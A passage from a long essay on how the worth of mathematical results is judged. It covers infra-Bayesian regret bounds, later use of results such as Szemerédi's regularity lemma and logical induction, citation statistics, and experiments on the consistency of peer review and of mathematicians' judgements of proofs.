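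The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by recording, for each distribution, the winnings expected from outcomes that the observation has ruled out. If there are Y yellow balls, that amount is Y/90 dollars. Guessing black is then worth (60 − Y)/90 + Y/90, which is 2/3 whatever Y is. Guessing red is worth (30 + Y)/90, which may be as little as 1/3, so you stick with black.

The programme's main results since 2024 are regret bounds. Regret is the reward a learner could have expected if it had known the right hypothesis from the start, minus the reward it actually gets. The standard example is a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Good methods keep the gambler's regret roughly proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. Playing a hundred times as many rounds then leads to only about ten times as much regret, so the average regret per round shrinks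 towards zero.

In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) extended this example to machines that each have a set of possible distributions, from which an adversary picks one each time the gambler plays the machine. She measured regret against the best average reward that any machine guarantees. She proved an upper bound on the regret of a particular algorithm and, in special cases, lower bounds that hold for every algorithm. Her algorithm belongs to a well-known family that picks the machine with the highest optimistic estimate, so the gambler either does well or learns something from the estimate being wrong.

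Appel and Kosoy then developed a general theory that also covers tasks with many steps. They adapted to sets of distributions a quantity that Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 to measure how much reward a learner has to give up to find out which model is true. Their upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but they determine which classes of hypotheses can be learned with regret that grows as the number of rounds raised to some power below one. To estimate the models, they use an algorithm that imitates a prediction market, as logical induction does. An agent with low regret is also less pessimistic than its worst-case rule suggests, because if several of its hypotheses are true, it does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees.

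Appel and Kosoy's theory improves on a bound from outside agent foundations. In 2021 Yi Tian and three colleagues studied a learner who plays against opponents whose moves it can't see. They proved that such a learner can't in general do well compared with the best strategy in hindsight, and instead measured regret against what the learner could guarantee, as Kosoy later did. Ignoring slowly growing factors, their bound grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes, and Appel and Kosoy's grows as the square root of T. If T increases a millionfold, Tian's bound becomes ten thousand times as large, and Appel and Kosoy's a thousand times. But Appel and Kosoy's algorithm takes too much computation to be practical.

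The clearest example of work by people other than the founders is *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues. They describe what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. Fourteen people, most of them at universities, built it with a mentor in a training programme for AI safety research, and a workshop at that year's Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper. Brittany Gelb also published introductions to the theory in 2025.

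In the most informative experiment, the agent chose between two machines that pay out 70 and 30 per cent of the time, without knowing which is which. In risky worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent treated the safe and risky worlds as two possibilities without assigning them probabilities. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, it suffered a catastrophe in 4 per cent of runs, as did a Bayesian agent that knew the 99 per cent figure. A Bayesian agent that thought only 1 per cent of worlds were risky did so in 65 per cent. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6 points, equal to the regret from choosing the worse machine 99 times, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

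The experiment shows that the theory can be implemented on a computer, and that the agent's caution helps it do better than a badly mistaken Bayesian agent but hurts its performance otherwise. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent handles only small problems without multiple steps, and that its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The agent therefore doesn't achieve the kind of bound that Kosoy and Appel proved possible, and the experiment doesn't answer any of their open questions.

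People can clearly make progress on the programme's questions, but few besides the founders seem to have tried. Others may have gone unnoticed, since much of the field's discussion takes place on web forums, where it is hard to tell who is working on what. Six years is also short compared with the 17 years between Erdős and Turán's conjecture and Roth's theorem. In a field with a few dozen full-time researchers, even a fruitful idea would attract only a handful of people so soon, so the low number is weak evidence either way.

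The programme's regret bounds are good evidence that it does more than recast old results, because they are new theorems, and one of them improves on what specialists had proved for their own purposes. In its first years the programme might well have looked to an outsider like a field that keeps recasting old results, because most of the work went into definitions and a new formalism for ideas that others had studied for decades. The evidence would be stronger if those specialists now used the theory. Appel and Kosoy have left them a precise question, whether an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can also keep regret proportional to the square root of T. A learning theorist could work on this without accepting anything else in the programme.

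## Being used by others for years

Some results matter mainly as tools that people use while working on something else. Tao's list of good mathematics includes them as "useful" mathematics, meaning a lemma or method that people will use repeatedly in later work on a subject.

### Four kinds of later use

A later researcher can cite a result, apply it in a proof, adopt the method behind it, or rediscover it independently.

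Citing a result takes less effort than using it in any other way. Smolinsky, Sage and colleagues point out in *Citations versus expert opinions* (2020) that mathematicians have fewer reasons to cite than other scientists, because they seldom need to dispute or correct earlier work. Apart from crediting the theorems they use, they cite mainly to persuade readers that a problem is interesting and deep. A citation made to persuade shows only that the author knows of the result and expects mentioning it to help.

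*Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) explains that to apply a theorem, a mathematician has to settle which version they mean, show that its conditions hold, and say what they are substituting into it. If the theorem is false, or weaker than its author claimed, the proof that applies it fails too.

A method can be worth adopting even when the theorem it was meant to prove has no valid proof, as with the construction that Green and Tao borrowed. Borrowers have to understand a method well enough to adapt it, but their changes may make its source hard to trace.

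Rediscovery can't come from friendship or fashion, since the second discoverer doesn't know about the first. Levin and Cook's independent discovery of NP-completeness suggested that the idea met a need in more than one place. But people also keep rediscovering easy facts, and a second discovery doesn't show that anyone has a use for the result.

Use in a proof is the strongest evidence of the four, provided that the user has no tie to the author and wanted the new theorem for other reasons. It is also hard to fake. Authors can agree to cite one another, but a stranger stuck on a problem has no reason to use a worse result as a favor. Anyone can check whether the result was needed by trying to prove the theorem without it. The evidence comes late because the stranger first has to hear of the result, learn it, meet a problem it fits, and solve that problem.

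### A lemma from inside another proof

Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a step in his 1975 proof about arithmetic progressions, shows that every very large network looks roughly like a patchwork of random ones. Suppose that 30 per cent of the possible links between two groups of points are present. The pair is regular if every sizeable part of one group also has about 30 per cent of its possible links to every sizeable part of the other. By the lemma, one can divide the points of any network into groups of nearly equal size so that almost all pairs of groups are regular. The number of groups needed has a limit that depends only on how much irregularity one will tolerate, so the limit is the same for a million points as for a trillion.

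Szemerédi first proved the lemma only for the networks that came up in his proof, and published the general version in 1978. By then he and Ruzsa had used it to prove that if a network of n points has fewer than some tiny fixed fraction of n³ triangles, then deleting a small fraction of n² links can destroy all of them. The proof takes four steps, and the result implies Roth's theorem.

1. Divide the points into many groups, as the lemma allows.
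2. Delete every link inside a group, every link between two groups that are not a regular pair, and every link between two groups that have hardly any links. Together these make up only a small fraction of n².
3. If a triangle survives, its corners lie in three different groups, and any two of these groups form a regular pair with a fair number of links.
4. Links spread that evenly among three groups produce a fixed fraction of n³ triangles. The network had fewer than that, so no triangle can have survived.

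Computer scientists later found a use for this unrelated to progressions. In property testing, a program looks at a few random places in a huge object and has to tell whether the object has some property or is far from having it. Suppose that ridding a network of n points of triangles would require deleting at least n²/100 links. By the fact above, the network must then contain at least a fixed fraction of n³ triangles, so a program that checks enough random triples of points will almost certainly find one, and the number of triples it needs doesn't depend on n. In 2006 Noga Alon, Eldar Fischer, Ilan Newman and Asaf Shapira showed, in a paper subtitled "it's all about regularity", that a program can test a property of networks in this way exactly when a rough description of a regular division is enough to decide it.

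*Very large graphs* (2009) describes the lemma as a fundamental tool in graph theory, and as a way to scale down a network that is too big to study directly, such as the internet, to a small one with similar properties. Others have used it even though its limit on the number of groups is a tower of powers of 2, whose successive values are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with almost 20,000 digits. Gowers proved in 1997 that some networks do need tower-sized numbers of groups. *Deterministic vs Non-deterministic Graph Property Testing* (2013) uses the lemma to prove that if a program can test a property with the help of a hint, it can also test it without one, though with a bound of this size. *A polynomial regularity lemma for semi-algebraic hypergraphs* (2015) reduces the bound to a fixed power for networks that come from geometry, such as one that links two discs whenever they overlap.

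The best-known early uses of the lemma were by Szemerédi and people he knew. After his work with Ruzsa, he and three others used it in 1983 to answer a question about Ramsey's theorem. Erdős, Péter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl published an important use without him in 1986, eleven years after the original proof. The 2025 paper *Polynomial Property Testing* cites at least ten works on regularity and its consequences.

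### Galois

Others took much longer to use Galois's ideas. He wanted to know which polynomial equations can be solved with a formula that uses only arithmetic and roots. The solutions of a polynomial equation can be rearranged in certain ways that keep every algebraic relation with rational coefficients among them true. For x² = 2, for instance, one can swap √2 and −√2. Galois collected these rearrangements into what he called a group, and showed that a formula exists exactly when the group can be broken down into steps of a certain simple kind. For most equations of degree five, the group can't be broken down this way, so no such formula exists.

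In 1831 Siméon Denis Poisson reported to the Paris Academy of Sciences that Galois's argument was neither clear enough nor developed enough for him to judge whether it was right. Galois died after a duel the next year, aged 20. Joseph Liouville published the manuscript in 1846, and the theory became a standard part of algebra only around 1870, when Camille Jordan wrote a treatise on it. The Galois representations in Wiles's proof build on Galois's theory.

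Hardly anyone could have used Galois's theory before 1846, because few people had seen it and those who had found it obscure. Lack of use counts against a result only if people who might need it have read and understood it. Galois is also an unusual case. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo, 2011) cites a study that followed papers from 1980 for 21 years. The study found that papers with few or no citations in their first three to five years very rarely became highly cited later, although it warned that three years is too short a wait in mathematics. Nobody can count the good ideas that stayed unknown because no one brought them to attention, as Liouville did for Galois's.

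### How slowly citations gather

Abramo and his colleagues followed papers that researchers in Italy published in 2001. By the end of 2003, 36 per cent of the mathematics papers had been cited, compared with 67 per cent of the biology papers. By the end of 2008, the figures were 55 and 78 per cent. Yearly citations to the biology papers peaked two to four years after publication, while those to the mathematics papers were still rising in 2008.

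Part of the delay comes from publishing. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) found that the mathematics journals it studied took one to three years to publish a paper. Mathematicians also keep citing old work for longer. A journal's cited half-life is the median age of its articles cited in a given year. *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature* (Davis and Cochran, 2015) found an average of 6.5 years across more than 13,000 journals in all fields, while it exceeds ten for most mathematics journals. Some theoretical papers in mathematics and physics take more than 40 years to fall to half their peak rate of citations, according to *Reputation and Impact in Academic Careers* (2013).

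Even after a long wait, citations agree only loosely with what experts admire. From 1995 to 2006 the editors of *Mathematical Reviews*, a database of reviews of nearly all published mathematics, picked out 927 works as especially important, with advice from distinguished mathematicians. They chose them soon after publication or even before, when there were few citations to go by. Smolinsky and his colleagues studied the 734 that the Web of Science, a large citation index, classes under mathematics. Only 122 of these, about one in six, ended up among the most cited 1 per cent of mathematics articles, and articles in the *Annals of Mathematics*, whose referees have the highest standards in the field, did even worse. Smolinsky and his colleagues call the relationship negligible.

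That is too harsh if one treats citations as evidence in the way set out earlier. An article that the editors picked was about 19 times as likely as any other to become highly cited. A high count therefore raises the chance that experts admired a paper, but only from about one in 220 to one in 13, because the editors picked so few. An ordinary count is very weak evidence that experts did not admire a paper, because five out of six admired articles had one. Counts also miss the results that people have absorbed most completely. Mathematicians usually cite only the less familiar theorems they use, so nobody cites Galois for the idea of a group.

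### Prizes for old papers

Theoretical computer science formally recognizes papers that have been used for years. Its two main conferences, the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS) and the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), both give Test of Time awards to papers from about 10, 20 and 30 years earlier. Under the rules of FOCS (2022), a committee looks for long-term impact, such as opening up a new area, introducing techniques, or solving a problem of lasting importance. It may also consider papers up to four years older than each target year. According to *FOCS Test of Time Awards* (2023), a post on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, the STOC rules are the same and few people send in nominations. The committee can also choose papers that nobody nominated.

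Leonard Schulman's 1992 paper on conversations over a noisy line won a 30-year award from FOCS in 2022. Ordinary error-correcting codes protect a message that travels one way, but in a conversation each reply depends on what came before, so one error can spoil everything after it. Schulman showed how two parties can protect a whole conversation while sending only a constant factor more data. FOCS cited the many papers "in the past decade" that built on his insights, and the research problems that grew out of them. Most of that evidence dates from 20 years or more after his result, so a committee in 2002 might well have passed the paper over. The PCP theorem also won an award in 2022, but FOCS says people recognized it as a breakthrough at once.

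### Counting what depends on a theorem

A citation doesn't show whether a proof needed the cited work, but computer-checked mathematics records every dependency. The largest such collection for the language Lean is Mathlib, a volunteer-built library. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps 8.4 million dependencies among the library's 308,129 definitions, theorems and other entries. The second most used entry, with 69,580 uses, was the rule that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number with given remainders on division by several numbers that share no factors, was not in the top 100. Lean itself inserted 74 per cent of the dependencies, for example to look up what a plus sign means. Li and colleagues conclude that such rankings measure technical usefulness, not mathematical depth.

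Others have tried to improve on a raw count. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score like the one Google first used to rank web pages. An entry scores highly if other high-scoring entries depend on it, or if it condenses a lot of mathematics into a short statement. *Connected Theorems* (Bérczi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find the theorems that each proof cites in ordinary papers.

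Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested whether use predicts which theorems mathematicians single out. He looked at Mathlib theorems that contributors had marked as the main results of a file, that appear on lists such as one of 100 famous theorems, or that have a name. For each measure, he calculated how often it ranked one of these theorems above an ordinary theorem from the same subfield, which would happen half the time by chance. Later use in the library ranked the singled-out theorem higher 58 to 63 per cent of the time. Features already visible when the theorem was proved, such as the length of the proof compared with the statement and the depth of the chain of results it depends on, did so 78 to 83 per cent of the time. Adding later use to these features didn't improve the ranking.

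This doesn't show that use is a poor sign of significance. The main result of a file is often where a line of work ends, so nothing else in the library may use it yet, and Mathlib doesn't record uses outside itself. Gangloff's labels also reflect which theorems are already famous, but for a new result we want to know whether it will deserve to be. For definitions, he found the reverse pattern. Later use did better (68 per cent) than the features visible at the start (61 per cent), and a language model asked to judge significance did worse than either (55 per cent). Logical inductors and reflective oracles are primarily definitions, with theorems showing that they exist and behave well. If Gangloff's finding extends to them, later use should be a better sign of their significance than of a typical theorem's.

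### Who has used results from agent foundations

In late 2026, six searches of the preprint collection arXiv for later uses of four results found nine papers, five connected with logical induction and four with reflective oracles. Three of the searches were for logical induction, and there was one each for reflective oracles, finite factored sets and Cartesian frames.

Two of the nine repeat earlier work. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is a shorter account of logical induction by its inventors, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is Leike's doctoral thesis, which includes the solution to the grain of truth problem.

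Two of the papers use reflective oracles in proofs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) gave the original solution to the grain of truth problem, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extended it. Taylor, one of the oracles' inventors, co-authored both papers. The later paper leaves open how central the oracles are among the possible solutions.

Two papers develop a similar method for another purpose. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) considers agents that repeatedly make decisions, such as bets on digits of pi. The agents must keep testing every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and follow those that correctly predict high rewards. These hypotheses play a similar role to the traders in logical induction, but the theory covers choices as well as beliefs. Demski, then at MIRI, was a co-author, so this is use by a colleague. *Embedded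 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) is closer to use by outsiders. It describes agents that predict themselves and one another, and builds its own "reflective" oracle for them. The predictor's forecasts depend on the oracle, and the oracle's answers must match what the predictor would forecast, so the proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as the 2015 paper did. The paper therefore adopts the earlier method but doesn't rely on the earlier oracle.

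The other three describe logical induction but don't rely on it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), which Critch co-wrote after helping to invent logical induction, criticizes the theory for setting no upper limit on what a reasoner can do. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and restates the algorithm as the solution to a related problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains it to mathematicians who might join the field.

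The searches found no later use of the other two results, both published in 2021. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives a way to infer which of several variables came first. One can describe two coin tosses by the result of each, or by the first result and whether the two match. Each description splits the four possible outcomes into independent factors, and one variable comes before another if the factors that determine it are among those that determine the other. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) uses a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each thing the environment might do, and the resulting world in each cell. The paper notes that these tables are exactly Chu spaces, which mathematicians had studied since the 1970s. This shows that the structure is useful in more than one place, but most of the credit belongs to the earlier work on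 Chu spaces.

These counts are lower limits. The searches covered one collection and matched words rather than ideas. They did not use a citation index, which would probably list many more papers that mention logical induction. They also missed at least one paper, from 2024, in which Garrabrant and several co-authors extended finite factored sets under the name "factored space models". Work on web forums, where much of the field publishes, would not appear either.

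Within those limits, the searches found nobody without ties to the inventors who needed one of the four results to prove something else. Reflective oracles and logical induction have only just become old enough for a ten-year award, and the other two will not be until 2031. When the regularity lemma was about as old, in the mid-1980s, its best-known uses were also in papers that Szemerédi had co-written, but those papers answered questions that other mathematicians had asked about triangles and Ramsey's theorem. Of the uses the searches found, only the work on the grain of truth problem clearly answered a question that other people had asked.

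## How large expert communities judge results, and how far they agree

Later use takes years to appear, but people have to decide much sooner which papers to publish, whom to hire and what to read. They rely on experts, who rely on much that nobody has written down. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston recalled that as a graduate student he was suspicious of how freely mathematicians used facts without proving them. Some of those facts had no written source, and some published theorems were generally known to be false. But when he asked, people could explain why a fact was true or send him to someone who could. He concluded that mathematical knowledge exists mainly in the minds of people working on a topic and in their contact with one another, and that papers only support it. He thought this was truer of geometry than of algebra.

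According to Thurston, one expert can often explain the proof of a significant theorem to another in a few minutes. A talk on the same proof takes an hour, and the paper takes hours or days to read. Most of the audience at a general departmental talk gets little from it because they work outside the subfield. A quick judgement of a theorem therefore has to come from the few people who already share its background. When Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, experts soon believed it because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The proof had a gap, which Wiles and Taylor later repaired, but the experts were right about the main ideas.

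Mathematicians also rate one another, through letters of recommendation, hiring decisions, referees' reports, invitations to speak and prizes. Thurston thought this system gives too much credit for proving theorems and too little for helping other people understand them. He also noticed that when a mid-ranking mathematician proves a theorem that others admire, that person often becomes much more productive, partly because people now take them more seriously. An early judgement can therefore cause some of the later successes that seem to confirm it.

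### Importance first, correctness later

Leading mathematics journals now judge a paper's importance before anyone checks its proofs. *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) describes this process using interviews with 87 editors and eight people at publishers, and 120 of the short assessments that editors receive. Until about 2000, one referee usually did both jobs. As submissions grew, editors began by asking a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on whether the results, if correct, deserve a place in the journal. One editor expects this to take one to five minutes. If the opinion is favourable, a referee, often a younger one, spends days or weeks on the details. Some editors estimated that a paper that reaches this stage has an 80 to 90 per cent chance of acceptance, so the quick opinion largely decides the outcome at their journals.

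Experts usually express a paper's importance by naming journals, for instance by writing that it is good enough for one but clearly not for another. Several editors told Greiffenhagen that mathematicians agree very closely on how journals rank. He did not test this, and he spoke mostly to editors of highly ranked journals, who have the most reason to believe it. One of them complained that certain groups control the top journals, which therefore favour solutions to problems those groups posed. Others worried that a quick look can miss an important idea hidden in technical details. Experts know who wrote the paper and have often heard the author lecture on it. This gives them access to the unwritten knowledge Thurston described, but also lets the author's reputation influence their opinion.

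### The 2008 dispute over simple proofs

Theoretical computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, above all STOC and FOCS, where a committee of researchers chooses the papers. *A Guide for New Program Committee Members at Theoretical Computer Science Conferences* (2021) explains that about three people review each submission, or about five if a committee member wrote it. They then discuss the papers online, and the guide advises members with little time to focus on borderline papers.

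In March 2008, ten well-known theorists, including Karp, Goldwasser and Papadimitriou, published a statement objecting that these committees gave most weight to technical difficulty and treated a simple proof as a fault (Aaronson, Borodin and colleagues, 2008, *On evaluating conceptual contributions*). By a conceptual contribution they meant an idea that one can explain briefly, with little notation, and that changes how people see a subject. Cook's definition of NP-completeness would be an example. Once people understand such an idea, they find it obvious and forget that it wasn't. The ten suggested asking anyone who called an idea obvious, "was it obvious to you before reading this article?"

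That year's STOC committee had already agreed to be more open to such papers. It added a paragraph to its call for submissions encouraging papers that broaden the reach of theory or raise important new problems, and FOCS kept the paragraph for its own call. The theorist James Lee reported that, at the conference, the committee said it had accepted 80 of 325 submissions and its members had tried to treat a simple proof as a merit (Lee (2008), in *STOC Business Meeting, Part I*).

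Lee was not convinced. He argued that technical depth is one measure of whether a new idea adds anything, since we may have learned nothing from a new model that old methods can handle. In the discussion below his post, he illustrated this with a made-up paper. A company has to move a satellite between fixed positions and take pictures at each one. The pictures take an unpredictable time, and the company knows only the averages. The paper presents a fast method whose total time is never more than 50 per cent above the best possible. The method adds half of each position's average waiting time to every journey that starts or ends there. A tour arrives at each position once and leaves it once, so the two halves add up to one full wait, and a 1970s method for ordinary tours can then find the route. The problem sounds important, but the solution contains no new idea.

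The computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher replied that strong undergraduates could find this trick, and that nobody was asking STOC to accept such papers. The papers he had in mind offered insights that experts had missed. In *The "Conceptual" Debate* (2008) he proposed that the community regularly check which theory papers researchers in other fields cite, and ask why if STOC and FOCS had not published them. An anonymous commenter on Lee's post warned that a committee can tell whether a paper settles an open question, but tends to judge a conceptual paper by its authors' fame.

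Oded Goldreich, one of the ten, thought a year later that little had changed. In *What's wrong with STOC/FOCS?*, Goldreich (2009) blamed competition. He thought committees had come to act as judges in a contest, and that difficulty is easier to assess and defend than the importance of an idea. He said they often accepted papers he would grade 6 or 7 for difficulty and 3 or 4 for ideas, but rarely papers with a 7 for ideas and a 4 for difficulty. Salil Vadhan, another of the ten, argued that difficulty has no bearing on a paper's value, and that committees should ask how much people learn from it. Goldreich helped start a new conference that would give ideas more weight. Luca Trevisan, a theorist at Berkeley, feared the conference would penalize the hard, unglamorous work that a field also needs. After its first meeting in 2010, Goldreich liked the programme but thought the competitive attitude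 had survived.

Both sides argued from experience. Goldreich conceded that he couldn't prove attitudes had changed, and nobody had measured how committees weighed ideas against difficulty. Still, leading members of one well-established field disagreed in public about what their best conferences should reward.

### Two committees, the same papers

One can measure agreement by giving the same papers to two committees that don't communicate. Hannah Bast of the University of Freiburg did this in 2018 with the 51 submissions to the more practical track of the European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA). Bast matched two committees of twelve by gender, seniority, continent and specialism (Bast 2018, *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment*). Each was to accept about 24 per cent of the papers. Committees that chose at random would have shared about 24 per cent of their choices. The actual figure was 58 per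 cent, according to Bast's analysis in Communications of the ACM, *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*. The University of Freiburg's page about the experiment gives slightly different counts, which imply 64 per cent.

The committees agreed most about weak papers. One committee had 20 clear rejects and the other 17, meaning papers that at least one reviewer strongly opposed and none supported. Neither committee considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects. They agreed less about strong papers. Nine papers received the top score from all their reviewers on one committee, but the other committee rejected four of these, and only two received top scores from both. In the most extreme case, every reviewer on one committee praised a paper's strong results, while the other committee doubted that the results were significant, apparently without disputing their correctness.

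Among papers with some chance of acceptance, the two committees at first put roughly 73 per cent of pairs in the same order. After the members of each committee had read and discussed one another's reviews, this rose to just over 80 per cent, and a further round of comparing borderline papers did not raise it. If members had merely followed their most confident colleague, there would be no reason to expect the two separate committees to move closer together. The experiment was small, though, and it covered practical work on algorithms, where reviewers can also look at how fast a program runs. Committees that judge pure theory may agree more or less often.

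Larger experiments in machine learning found less agreement. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits a 2014 experiment in which the organizers of the conference now called NeurIPS gave about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two committees. The committees agreed on only 43 per cent of the papers they accepted. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than 9,000 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that a different committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Decisions had not become noticeably less consistent as the field grew, nor had they become more consistent.

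### One proof, 112 opinions

Mathematicians agree far more about whether a proof is valid than about how good it is. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe a study in which Keith Weber and Jennifer Czocher showed five arguments to nearly 100 mathematicians. More than 98 per cent agreed on three of them, accepting two textbook proofs and rejecting an argument that only checked examples. They split over the other two, with 62 per cent accepting a proof that used a computer and 39 per cent accepting a picture proof.

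Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty is not simplicity*, used a method from personality research to study how mathematicians judge the quality of proofs. They asked mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of a long list of adjectives described it. The adjectives fell into four groups, concerning beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness. Mathematicians were hardly more likely to call a proof beautiful if it was simple, contrary to a common belief.

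In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014), Inglis and Aberdein gave 112 mathematicians the same short proof that if finitely many points in a plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them.

1. Draw every line that passes through at least two of the points.
2. Among all pairs of a marked point and a line that misses it, choose the pair with the smallest distance between them. Call the point P and the line L.
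3. Suppose L contains three or more marked points. Drop a perpendicular from P to L. At least two of the marked points on L lie on the same side of its foot, though one may be at the foot itself.
4. Draw the line from P to the farther of these two points. The nearer point is closer to this new line than P is to L, which contradicts the choice in step 2. So L contains exactly two marked points.

*Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection of especially beautiful proofs, includes this proof and calls it "simply the best". The mathematicians disagreed about it on all four scales. For beauty, 60 per cent rated it below the midpoint and 32 per cent above. The largest group, 51 people, found it beautiful, precise and useful. Another 36 gave it low marks for everything, and 25 thought it useful but neither beautiful nor precise. Neither career stage nor field (pure or applied mathematics) reliably predicted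 the ratings, though only about one in six of the mathematicians did applied work.

A single proof can't show how much mathematicians disagree in general, and a rating from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate" leaves each person to decide what counts as beautiful. Comparisons produced much more agreement. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition, two at a time, and choose the one that explained it better. The mathematicians agreed to an extremely high degree. People may thus agree on which of two similar things is better while disagreeing on how good either is. This gives little help to an editor comparing a theorem in topology with one in number theory, because the study compared only proofs of the same proposition.

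### Which theorems people and AI models pick out

Gangloff's study of formal libraries also compared three groups, those who mark a file's main results, those who list famous theorems and those who name theorems, to see whether they favour the same features of a theorem and its proof. A single set of feature weights for all three groups kept 91 to 99 per cent of the above-chance accuracy he got by fitting each group separately. All three favoured theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements and rest on a deep chain of earlier results from several subfields.

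The groups had similar taste in kinds of theorem, but they rarely chose the same ones. For any two groups, at most a tenth of the theorems picked by either were picked by both, partly because a list of landmarks and a list of a file's main results serve different purposes. Giving each subfield its own weights did not improve the predictions, nor did it help across about 30 categories of ordinary research papers. Individual authors had small, stable preferences. These results fit Inglis and Aberdein's finding that a mathematician's area does little to predict how they will rate a proof.

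Gangloff also asked an AI model to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. Given the proof, the model predicted the selections about as well as the features did, and better for the curated lists, probably because its training data reflected which theorems people usually teach and celebrate. When later papers cited only one of two results from the same research paper, the model ranked the cited one higher 59 per cent of the time. Ranking by the authors' own choices, such as which results to state in the introduction, did so 62.5 per cent of the time. The model dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

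*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared how twelve AI models and human participants rated school contest problems for interest and difficulty. The main study recruited 63 people online. Most models came close to the people's average ratings of interest, but only one reproduced how widely those ratings varied. The models also tended to equate interest with difficulty, as Aaronson and colleagues had criticized committees for doing. For a typical person, one rating accounted for about half of the variation in the other, while for the models built to reason step by step it accounted for at least 90 per cent. The study used only 18 problems and no research mathematics, so it doesn't establish that AI models would judge new theorems the same way, but an editor who used them as referees would have reason to check.

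### Theory-builders and problem-solvers

Some disagreements last because they concern what mathematics is for. Timothy Gowers described the best-known one in his 2000 essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. He asked whether the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or the point of understanding mathematics is to solve problems better. Most mathematicians see some truth in both views. Gowers used "theory-builders" for those who lean towards the first, such as Michael Atiyah, and "problem-solvers" for those who lean towards the second, such as Erdős.

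Gowers, a problem-solver, thought that theory-building subjects enjoyed more prestige. Theory-builders often saw combinatorics, the study of finite structures such as networks, as a set of unrelated puzzles. He replied that its unifying ideas are rules of thumb rather than theorems, so outsiders don't notice them. One such rule is to try a random structure when you want a large one with no conspicuous pattern.

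Erdős used this idea in the 1940s to study how large a gathering can be before Ramsey's theorem forces it to contain k mutual acquaintances or k mutual strangers. Suppose k is 20 and a coin toss decides whether each pair among 1,024 people know each other. The gathering contains fewer than 2¹³⁹ groups of 20. Each group has 190 pairs, so the probability that it consists entirely of acquaintances or entirely of strangers is 2⁻¹⁸⁹. The chance that at least one group does is therefore less than one in 10¹⁴, so there must be a gathering of 1,024 with no such group. Erdős and George Szekeres had already shown that every gathering of 4ᵏ people, about a trillion for k = 20, does contain one.

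Gowers wrote that he was almost embarrassed to admit he had spent many months trying to narrow this gap, since many mathematicians would see the question as a puzzle. In 2023 Marcelo Campos and three colleagues replaced the 4 with a slightly smaller number, the first improvement of that kind since 1935. Combinatorics had gained prestige by then, and Szemerédi, as pure a problem-solver as Erdős, had won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2012.

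Friedman noticed a related split. In his experience, mathematicians disagree enormously about how to evaluate mathematics, but nearly all admire the solution of a problem that strong people have tried and failed to solve, and most prize an unexpected link between areas. They can still disagree about the method, and many prefer a solution that uses heavy machinery to one that uses an extremely clever trick, because they expect the machinery to help solve other problems. This preference troubles Friedman, who cares only about what we learn from a theorem. He would value Gödel's second incompleteness theorem just as much if its proof were very easy.

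The two cultures therefore weigh the markers differently. Theory-builders look for unification and connection and may see an isolated solved problem as a curiosity, while problem-solvers may see a new framework as empty if it hasn't yet solved anything. Which side has more influence varies by field. Gowers complained that pure mathematicians undervalued hard solutions to particular problems, and a few years later Goldreich and his colleagues complained that theoretical computer scientists overvalued them.

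### How early mistakes get corrected

A committee's mistake matters less when the author can try another committee. If a good paper has an even chance with each one, it has a 7 in 8 chance of being accepted within three attempts, which take about a year and a half because STOC and FOCS each meet once a year. A larger field has more committees to try, though the NeurIPS experiments suggest that its individual committees are no more consistent.

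Resubmitting a paper doesn't help against a prejudice that all the committees share. Program committees rejected early versions of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's paper on interactive proofs three times before STOC accepted it in 1985. If committees decided by coin toss, they would reject one paper in eight three times in a row, so the rejections don't prove a prejudice. But the paper mainly contributed new definitions, a kind of work that Aaronson and colleagues, including Goldwasser, thought committees undervalued.

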